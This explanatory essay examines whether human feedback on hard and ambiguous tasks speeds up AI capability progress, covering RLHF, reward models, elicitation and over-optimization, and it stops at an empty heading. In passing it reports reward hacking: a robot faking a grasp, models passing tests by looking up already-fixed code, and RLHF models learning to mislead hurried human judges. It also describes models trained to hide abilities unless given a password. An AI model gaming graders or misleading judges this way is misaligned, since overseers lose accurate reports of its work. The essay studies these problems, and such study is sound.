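# Whether human feedback on hard and ambiguous tasks speeds up AI capability progress

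## How human judgement enters the training of AI models

Human feedback is a person's judgement of a task or of a model's output that a developer uses to train an AI model or to choose its training data. It can be as quick as clicking the better of two chatbot answers, or as laborious as turning a real software bug into an exercise with a pass mark. Developers of large language models (programs that produce text and code by predicting what comes next) first used it to make models follow instructions and give answers that people liked. Whether it also speeds up gains in capability depends a good deal on the stage of training at which developers use it.

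### From raw text to scored attempts

Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Current models are trained on more than ten trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) both select this range, the highest on the EU's disclosure form.

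A pretrained model can continue almost any text, including bad text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which needs to have seen common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should draw on the rarer good code in its data when it writes code. The later stages of training teach the model to favour the good code.

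Fine-tuning on demonstrations comes next. People write the answers they want the model to give, and developers train the model to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs no written answer. The model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody needs to know how to do the task well, as long as the grader, human or automated, can tell a better attempt from a worse one. In practice the stages overlap. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and task-building startups for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, found that labs also reuse successful attempts as examples to imitate.

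People can exercise judgement in this last stage by choosing the tasks, choosing between the model's outputs, or writing the standard a grader uses to score them. Developers' own documents show people doing at least the first two. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its training summary lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning, as well as chats from users who press a feedback button or otherwise allow the use of their data. OpenAI used experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work. Neither company's summary quantifies any of this.

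### Choosing between outputs

Researchers had long trained systems on people's choices at a small scale, and in 2017 a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind extended the method to modern neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts with the example of a robot doing chores such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that goes up when the robot does better, and it is not clear how to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to give a high reward when the egg is properly scrambled.

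A simulated robot began by moving at random. The software showed a person two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and the person picked the better one, called it a tie, or declined to compare them. A neural network learned from the choices made so far to score the robot's movements. The reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the robot to raise its predicted score, which produced new clips to judge, and the process repeated.

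Teaching a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips this way took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

To demonstrate the flip, a person would have had to steer the robot joint by joint, and its body is quite unlike a human one. The OpenAI researchers did try specifying the flip. They spent two hours on a formula based on the robot's rotation, height and speed, but they thought the result was much less elegant than the flip learned from human feedback. They could also have asked people to score each clip out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips far more consistently than they score them. Comparison is also easy for some writing tasks. In *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, Lambert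 sets two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. Most readers can answer in seconds, whether or not they could write a good poem themselves.

One backflip is weak evidence, especially since the researchers both gave the feedback and judged the result. Their tests on tasks with a known reward are more informative. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two are hard to understand in that game. Choosing the better attempt is easier than demonstrating the task only when the judge can see what is happening. OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera,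 so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers had to add visual cues to help the judges gauge depth.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also tested which judgements to collect and when. They trained several reward predictors and showed people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most, expecting those comparisons to be the most informative. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. A program that played Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The early comparisons covered only early behaviour, so the predictors' scores were unreliable for anything the program did later.

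### Turning choices into a score

For language models, a comparison is a record that a person preferred one of two outputs for the same prompt. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory textbook, derives it in a few lines. Suppose every output has a hidden strength s, greater than zero, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

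P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A neural network's raw score can be any number, positive or negative, so write each strength as an exponential, s = e^r, where r is the score. Then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^−z), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, z is the difference, 1, and the sigmoid gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A judge should therefore pick A about 73 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

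Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73 percent, since only the difference matters. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. This is a problem for hard tasks, because when both answers are wrong, the comparison records only which one the judge liked better, not that either is wrong.

A reward model is trained on such judgements to score new outputs as the judges would. To build one, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number per answer instead of a next token. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. For each comparison, the loss, which training minimises, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person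 picked B, so choices that the reward model failed to predict change its weights more.

The model does not represent disagreement or doubt well. It explains everybody's choices with one hidden score per output, so two judges with different tastes look like one judge who makes mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, and discarded the pairs that the judge could not compare. These choices are sensible for judging backflips, but on an ambiguous task, where more than one answer is defensible, the discarded pairs may be the interesting ones.

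Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning can train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) extended it from robots and games to text. Labellers picked the best of four continuations so that they had to read each prompt only once.

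Left to itself, this last step tends to go wrong. A reward model is accurate on the sort of text its judges saw, and a language model that chases a high score will wander off into text they never saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one that came out of fine-tuning on demonstrations. For each output the quantity to maximise is

r(output) − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

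where β sets how strict the penalty is. (Averaged over the trained model's outputs, the log term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and most papers call this the KL penalty.) With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.23 from its score, and one that has become a thousand times as probable loses 0.69. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. It has a price for anyone who hopes to get new abilities out of RLHF, because it favours outputs that the starting model already found fairly likely.

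Rafailov and colleagues showed that this penalised objective has an exact solution. In that solution, an output's reward equals β times the log ratio in the formula above, plus a term that cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

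In an appendix to the textbook, Lambert compares two answers to the question of what RLHF is, one from the open model Tülu 3 before DPO and one from after. The answer from the version with fine-tuning alone was four paragraphs of plain prose. The answer after DPO was longer, with numbered points, bold headings and separate sections on applications and challenges. Lambert notes that the two contain much the same information.

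### Writing the standard

A reward model's standard is implicit in thousands of human choices, and nobody can determine it by inspecting the model's weights, whereas other graders apply a written standard.

The simplest case is a verifiable reward, a score from an automatic check such as a known answer or a unit test. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, a few lines of code compare the model's final answer with 42 and return 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to tasks with an outcome that a program can check, whereas reward models work almost anywhere but are opaque. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even with an automatic check for correctness, a developer still has to decide what to reward and by how much, since length, style and consistency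 may also matter.

For tasks with no answer key, developers can use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), each criterion gets a yes or a no, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. For a question about how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, the rubric might give 3 points for the correct limit, 2 for a warning about liver damage and 1 for plain language. A plainly worded answer with the right limit but no warning would earn 4 out of 6, or 0.67. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

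The grader that checks outputs against a rubric is usually another language model. Its judgements are called AI feedback and take the same form as human feedback. An early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People wrote a list of principles, and a model used them to judge which of two outputs was better. People therefore contributed about a page of text instead of thousands of choices. They can contribute even less with some methods that Shan and Shao catalogue, in which a model writes the rubric or revises it during training, so a person may not have set the rubric's standard.

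### Choosing the tasks

Barber and Denain define a task as a prompt that sets an objective, together with a grader that determines how far an attempt met it. The environment is the actions available to the model and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. In one of their examples, the environment is a working copy of Excel. A task in it might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, with a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. Such an environment can hold hundreds of tasks. Coding environments more often hold just one, in which the model is given a snapshot of a software project with some failing tests and told to make them pass.

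Specialist startups, older data-labelling firms and the labs' own staff build these environments and tasks. Building the environment is mostly engineering. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and prompting skill matter more than machine learning skill for creating the tasks. The task builder has to know what competent work looks like in a field such as accounting or biology, which parts of it are worth practising, and roughly what the current model can do, because the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves.

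The builder also has to foresee how a grader could reward the wrong thing. A researcher in the same interviews observed that many solutions to a coding task may pass the unit tests though only some are well designed, and the tests score them all the same. Models have also passed tests without solving the problem, by looking up later versions of a project in which the bug was already fixed. The interviewees consistently ranked resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of a task. Builders rarely achieve it on the first try, and one founder reported needing "many many iterations" of checking.

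## What it would mean to accelerate capability progress

After a laboratory pays for human feedback on hard and ambiguous tasks, some measure of its model usually improves, but this can happen for different reasons. The model may have gained a new ability, or it may now reliably show an ability it already had, which researchers call elicitation. Judges may approve of its answers more often although the answers are no better. Or its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, may have risen more than its usefulness for the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

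### An answer the model already had

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, to three small open models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. For 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 tries, but when the researchers added that answer to the candidates, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one. They had trained the classifier on other questions, so it had not learned these facts from its own training data.

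If a model contains the answer to a question but almost never outputs it, the model is, for a user's purposes, unable to answer. This affects what kind of human feedback could help. A person who picks the better of two outputs can reward the answer only if it appears in one of them, which it almost never does. A person can avoid this problem by writing the answer out.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models to see how training affects them. They fine-tuned capable models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it does the task well, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Without the password, the locked models possessed the ability to program but did not exhibit it.

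The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning on scored attempts often worked too. A model can't learn to program from one example, so the training must have elicited an existing ability. Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to elicit. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have elicited some of these abilities from real models long after the models were released.

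Someone who saw only the scores before and after would have taken this for learning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to separate the two cases by how much information the training had to put in. With the loss on each correct answer counted in bits, their measure adds up, over all n examples,

loss on the example just before training on it − the final model's average loss on new examples

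Suppose two models each start with a loss of 4 bits per answer and end at 1. The first model's loss falls to 1 bit after a single example, so its total loss above the final level is 3 bits, however many examples follow. The second model's loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, so its excess averages 1.5 bits per example and totals about 1,500. Both models start and finish with the same loss, but the second absorbs about 500 times as much information from the examples.

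Real models show such differences. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning and finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

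Elicitation still counts as progress for anyone who uses the model, but it takes few examples and its gains are limited. If a handful of examples brings out most of an ability, another hundred thousand judgements of the same kind will bring out little more.

### Approval and test scores

Human approval of a model's outputs can rise without the model becoming more capable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After RLHF, human approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The judges also made more mistakes, with their error rate on programs rising from 31.3 to 45.7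 percent. The trained model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. However, the researchers had no large set of human judgements of programs to train on, so they imitated a hurried judge by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Training with a more careful judge might have made the model better at programming.

Benchmarks have a similar gap. SWE-bench Verified uses unit tests to grade whether a model can fix real software bugs. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes by recent AI agents that pass those tests. METR adds that more elicitation or human feedback might make the agents more useful. Feedback that taught an agent to write acceptable code might leave its test score unchanged, so the benchmark can also understate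 progress.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Even a real improvement is hard to size up. Nobody can say whether five more points on a maths test are worth more than five on a law exam. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such improvements into a common currency, the amount of training compute (calculation) that would have bought the same thing. They do it in four steps:

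1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance p.
2. Apply the technique to a model trained with the same compute C, and measure its performance p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

In one of their examples of human feedback, people marked each step in a model's maths solutions as right or wrong, and researchers trained a second model on the marks to pick the best of many solutions. The second model scored about 8 percentage points higher than one trained only on whether the final answers were correct. Using about 200 times more training compute had raised scores by 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the marks improved the score as much as multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

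That figure leaves out the cost of human labor, because Davidson and colleagues count only compute. The annotators marked 800,000 steps, which at five seconds each is more than 1,100 hours of work. Leaving out labor is tolerable when comparing prompting techniques, but labor is the main expense of human feedback.

Their other caveats are also serious. They ran no experiments and took all their numbers from other people's papers, which tend to report the tests on which a method does best. Many of the estimates are only lower bounds. Toolformer, a small model that its developers taught to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. Toolformer showed no gain on translation. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, the estimates range from a more than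 3,900-fold gain at following instructions to no gain on many other language tests.

The measure breaks down where extra compute barely improves performance, because any improvement then makes C′ very large. One of the paper's fits gives a gain of 1,200,000 on a maths benchmark, for a model fine-tuned on well-cleaned scientific papers, with its final answer chosen by a vote among its attempts. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that training models to reason at length gives a gain of around 10 on several maths and science tests, but almost none on a test of guessing where a photo was taken. It also warns that a very large gain can refer to a training run that nobody could carry out because there isn't enough data.

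Gains can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. The paper compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. This growth required no new invention. If human feedback behaves the same way, one unchanged method could look like a series of new advances as models get bigger.

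### A step up or a faster rate

A capability gain can be converted into time by comparing it with the field's rate of progress. One measure of that progress is effective compute, which is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute from pretraining grows by more than ten times a year. If the growth is exactly tenfold, a fivefold gain is worth log(5) / log(10), or about 0.7 years, which is a little over eight months of ordinary progress.

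The table gives effective compute as a multiple of its starting level.

| After | Ordinary growth | One gain of 5, in the first year | A new gain of 5 every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 years | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 3 years | 1,000 | 5,000 | 125,000 |

A single fivefold gain keeps the developer five times ahead of where it would have been, a constant lead of 0.7 years, because growth is still tenfold a year. A new fivefold gain every year would raise growth to fiftyfold a year, which is 1.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, but only if each gain multiplies the ones before it. Davidson and colleagues suspect that gains on the same task do not multiply this way, and that some techniques, such as taking a vote among a model's answers, can provide a gain only once.

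The tenfold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess in the same article is that better software alone multiplies effective compute by about 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, and growth in actual compute adds to that. If effective compute grew fortyfold a year, a fivefold gain would save only about five months. Any such estimate also includes whatever human feedback already contributes, through better data among other things. A steady supply of feedback may help sustain the current rate, in which case only a larger or better supply would raise it.

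AI capability can make a one-off jump and also start improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trend lines to four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit for reasoning models was a one-off jump followed by a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. Those three mostly cover maths and programming, where programs can check the answers. The fourth, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

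It can take a while to tell a one-time jump in capability from a faster rate of progress. In November 2026, METR reported on Anthropic's internal models after an 11-week investigation. The models' benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could have seen a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos. That reading no longer holds once the unreleased models are included.

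The cause also can't be inferred from a faster rate alone. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic redacted details of what was driving the speed-up. The trend line would look the same whether human feedback played a large part or none.

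### Two laboratories

A comparison with what would have happened without the feedback would settle the question. For example, two laboratories could start with equal budgets, equally good staff and the same model. Laboratory A would spend its whole training budget on compute, while Laboratory B would shift a tenth of that money to paying people to judge hard cases, such as tasks where fewer than a quarter of the model's attempts succeed.

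B now trains with 0.9 times A's compute, so it needs only a small gain from the judgements, a factor of 1/0.9 or about 1.11 in effective compute, to match A. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, having a tenth less compute sets B back by only 17 days. If the judgements multiply B's effective compute by 5, B ends up with 4.5 times A's effective compute and a lead of nearly eight months.

B's lead may be narrow, though. If its experts all judged legal drafting, B could be far ahead of A in drafting and 17 days behind in everything else. A is also a weak baseline, because it could have spent the same tenth of its budget on automatic checks, AI feedback or many easy examples, and B's choice looks good only if it also beats those. Testing whether the difficulty of the tasks mattered would require a third laboratory that paid for the same amount of judging on randomly chosen tasks.

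The scoring should use tasks that B's judges never saw, drawn from several fields, and experts with enough time should check the answers. Otherwise B might win just by learning to gain approval. The laboratories should then repeat the whole process the next year. B's lead might stay at eight months, because the next model would have solved many of last year's hard cases anyway. The lead will widen only if each year's judgements add something that lasts.

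Comparing rival companies is a poor substitute for this experiment because they differ in many ways at once and copy each other. If A adopts B's method, B loses its lead, although both are further along than they would have been without the method. The method could then have a large effect on the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) even if there is no difference between the two laboratories.

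### The argument in five premises

The claim that human judgement of hard and ambiguous tasks speeds up capability progress needs all of the following:

1. Human judgement changes what models can do, and not only how they come across.
2. Judgements on hard cases teach a model more than judgements on other cases.
3. On ambiguous tasks, people's choices are consistent enough to learn from.
4. Nothing cheaper supplies the same gain.
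5. The gains add up to a faster frontier.

Everything else depends on premise 1. Elicitation satisfies it in a weak form, since an ability that never shows is of no use to anybody, but elicitation alone makes premise 5 hard to defend because there is eventually nothing left to elicit. Premise 3 does not require people to agree, because a model can learn from their choices as long as those choices follow some pattern. If lawyers reliably prefer one kind of answer and engineers another, a model can learn both preferences, provided that somebody recorded who was judging.

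The other failures would weaken the argument less. If models learn no more from hard cases than from easy ones, paying people to judge may still be worthwhile, but developers should stop paying extra for difficulty. If premise 3 is false, the argument still holds for hard tasks with a clear right answer, such as most of mathematics, though premise 4 is most doubtful there because a program can often check the answers. If premise 4 is false, human judgement works, but the money should be spent on something else. If only premise 5 is false, developers who buy more human judgement get better models some number of months sooner, and progress then continues at its old pace.

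## Whether choosing between outputs makes models more capable

InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 and described in 2022, is probably the best-documented attempt to improve a language model by having people choose between its outputs. The model is long obsolete, but OpenAI published how many people judged its outputs, how often they agreed with each other and which test scores fell.

### A small model that people preferred

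*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that about 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test, wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because ranking nine outputs produces 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time.

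The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. That figure fell to 71 percent when GPT-3 was given the best instruction-following prompt that two researchers could find in an hour each, so part of the gap came from how people prompted GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of the contractors who trained it.

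Most of the prompts were everyday ones from OpenAI's customers, and nearly half were requests for a piece of writing. OpenAI told the contractors to skip tasks that were very unclear and, generally, those they lacked the expertise for. So the best-known result in favour of RLHF comes from data that left out many of the hard and ambiguous tasks.

Davidson and colleagues calculated their compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 for instruction following by multiplying two estimates. Fine-tuning on written answers helped more than a 30-fold increase in training compute would have, and RLHF helped more than a further 130-fold increase. Only the factor of 130 comes from choosing between outputs. Davidson and colleagues call the total "overly optimistic" because it measures how often people prefer the model's answers, which is what RLHF trains a model to increase.

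They also estimated the gain at more than 130 on three other benchmarks. Two of these test summarising, and the third, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They found little or no gain on many other tests.

Even the TruthfulQA figure is doubtful, because it relies on the small InstructGPT beating the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI found that the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. If both comparisons hold for the same version of the test, the small GPT-3 also beat the large one. The gain of 130 would then show only that making GPT-3 bigger did not make it more truthful.

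Fine-tuning and RLHF used little compute compared with training GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues estimate that they took about 0.31 percent of GPT-3's training compute. OpenAI's figures put the share at 1.8 percent (4.9 units for fine-tuning and 60 for RLHF, against 3,640 for GPT-3).

### What the uneven gains suggest

InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 mainly where GPT-3 had failed to do what the user wanted. Extra pretraining compute tends to improve a model at most things, so if RLHF had the same effect as a training run a hundred times larger, most of InstructGPT's test scores should have risen.

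OpenAI picked several prompts to illustrate the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options and stopped. But GPT-3 answered this question in about half of its attempts, and it did such tasks more often when prompted carefully. French and code made up a tiny part of the contractors' data, so most of what InstructGPT knew about them must have come from pretraining, and training on human feedback elicited it.

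RLHF also made the model worse at some things, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. OpenAI reversed much of this decline by mixing pretraining text back into the training, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests.

A fairer test of new ability would give the model without RLHF all the help it needs to show what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) comes close to this. It compares GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF, using prompts that contained solved questions from similar exams, with explanations. Even before RLHF, the model could learn from these examples what kind of answer to give. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others, but the average was 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after, so RLHF added almost nothing. The result covers only what a multiple-choice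 exam can measure, and would miss a large improvement in writing legal memos, for example.

With less help, a model without post-training (all the stages after pretraining) can score very poorly. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests literary and linguistic analysis, and human graders gave two such models 2.5 and 2.7 percent of the available marks. The post-trained versions scored far higher. The models without post-training responded to every question but rarely gave the analysis it called for. Prompts and length limits also differed between the versions, and post-training includes much more than human comparisons. The benchmark therefore can't show how much RLHF contributes, though it does show how easily a before-and-after comparison can exaggerate what a model has learned.

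Premise 1, that human judgement changes what models can do, therefore holds at least in its weak form. People's choices made GPT-3 much more useful, but these results provide little evidence that those choices gave it new abilities.

### Whether more feedback keeps helping

InstructGPT was one model with one set of comparisons. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to measure the effect of putting more data and compute into RLHF. Their main model was GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The table gives its scores, in percent, after ordinary fine-tuning and after RLHF with a reward model of the same size.

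| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 48.2 | 51.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.3 | 85.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.4 | 71.0 |

Scores on the three hardest reasoning tests rose by two or three points, and general knowledge did not improve. Human comparisons may not have caused these gains. The reward model learned from preferences on chat, but from right-or-wrong labels on maths and code, which made up about 60 percent of the data. Hou and colleagues call the whole procedure RLHF, and their scores don't show how much each source contributed.

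Hou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scales less efficiently than pretraining. They found diminishing returns from everything they scaled up. Going from one attempt at each prompt to four during training brought most of the benefit of extra attempts. Going to 16 added little on most tests and significantly lowered the score on a test of general chat. Training on more prompts soon had little effect on test scores, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

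Larger models also gained less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same size. If that holds for frontier models, which are far larger, the same set of human choices will improve each new generation less unless the reward models improve too.

More encouragingly, they also found that scores rose considerably more when the reward model picked the best of several answers than when reinforcement learning trained the model against the same reward model. So the judgements contained useful information that the model did not learn in training, and a better training method might recover it.

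Collecting more prompts can even make a model worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell noticeably when the researchers raised the share of newly collected training data from 10 percent to 20 and then 50. They attribute this to a scarcity of good training prompts. If they are right, a developer gains more from choosing tasks well than from buying more judgements, which gives some support for paying people to find good tasks.

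### When a higher score means a worse answer

Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model are one reason for the poor scaling. A model trained against an imperfect score eventually learns to exploit the score's errors, and its answers then get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when answers are optimised against a learned reward model. Buying enough human judgements would have been far too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to imitate it. They then optimised against the smaller models, either with reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping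 the one that the smaller model scored highest (best-of-n).

At first the true score rose along with the imitation's. Then it levelled off and fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the starting model. The gain in true score closely followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

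where α reflects how fast optimisation helps at the start and β how fast the reward model's errors eat up the gain. As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. By the time d reaches 10 the gain is zero, and all that optimisation has achieved nothing.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in true score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error follow equally wide bell curves. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and error accounts for the other point. A higher score still means a better answer on average. For the true score to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern. They might, for example, be especially large on unusual answers of a kind the judges never saw.

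Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true score and reduced over-optimization. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times gave none. Developers try to limit over-optimization by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, but this penalty did not raise the best true score that Gao and colleagues could reach. In their set-up it had the same effect as stopping the training early, though they warn that other settings might change this.

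DPO and similar methods, which drop the separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that quality, measured by GPT-4's preferences, also rises and then falls with these methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the results well.

How much improvement can a given number of comparisons support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. Up to a constant, the achievable gain is

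√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the model may move from its starting point, again as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The reason is that comparisons can at most identify the best of the answers that people compared. The best of 10 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase buys less than the one before it.

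In their experiments, the gain followed this curve closely from 600 comparisons to 300,000. If the gain is strictly proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises it by only about 40 percent, and raising it another 40 percent would take more than 60 billion comparisons. A curve without the square root fitted almost as well, so the flattening is more certain than its exact shape. The pattern changed little when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

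The limit is less discouraging for human feedback on hard tasks than it looks. Aouad and colleagues used another reward model as the judge in their experiments, and they selected among answers that a fixed model had already produced instead of training the model. Any gain therefore had to come from eliciting abilities the model already had. The proof also assumes that nobody uses information about the answers' quality to decide which pairs to compare, so it does not cover a developer who sends experts the cases that the current reward model gets wrong.

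### Learning to persuade

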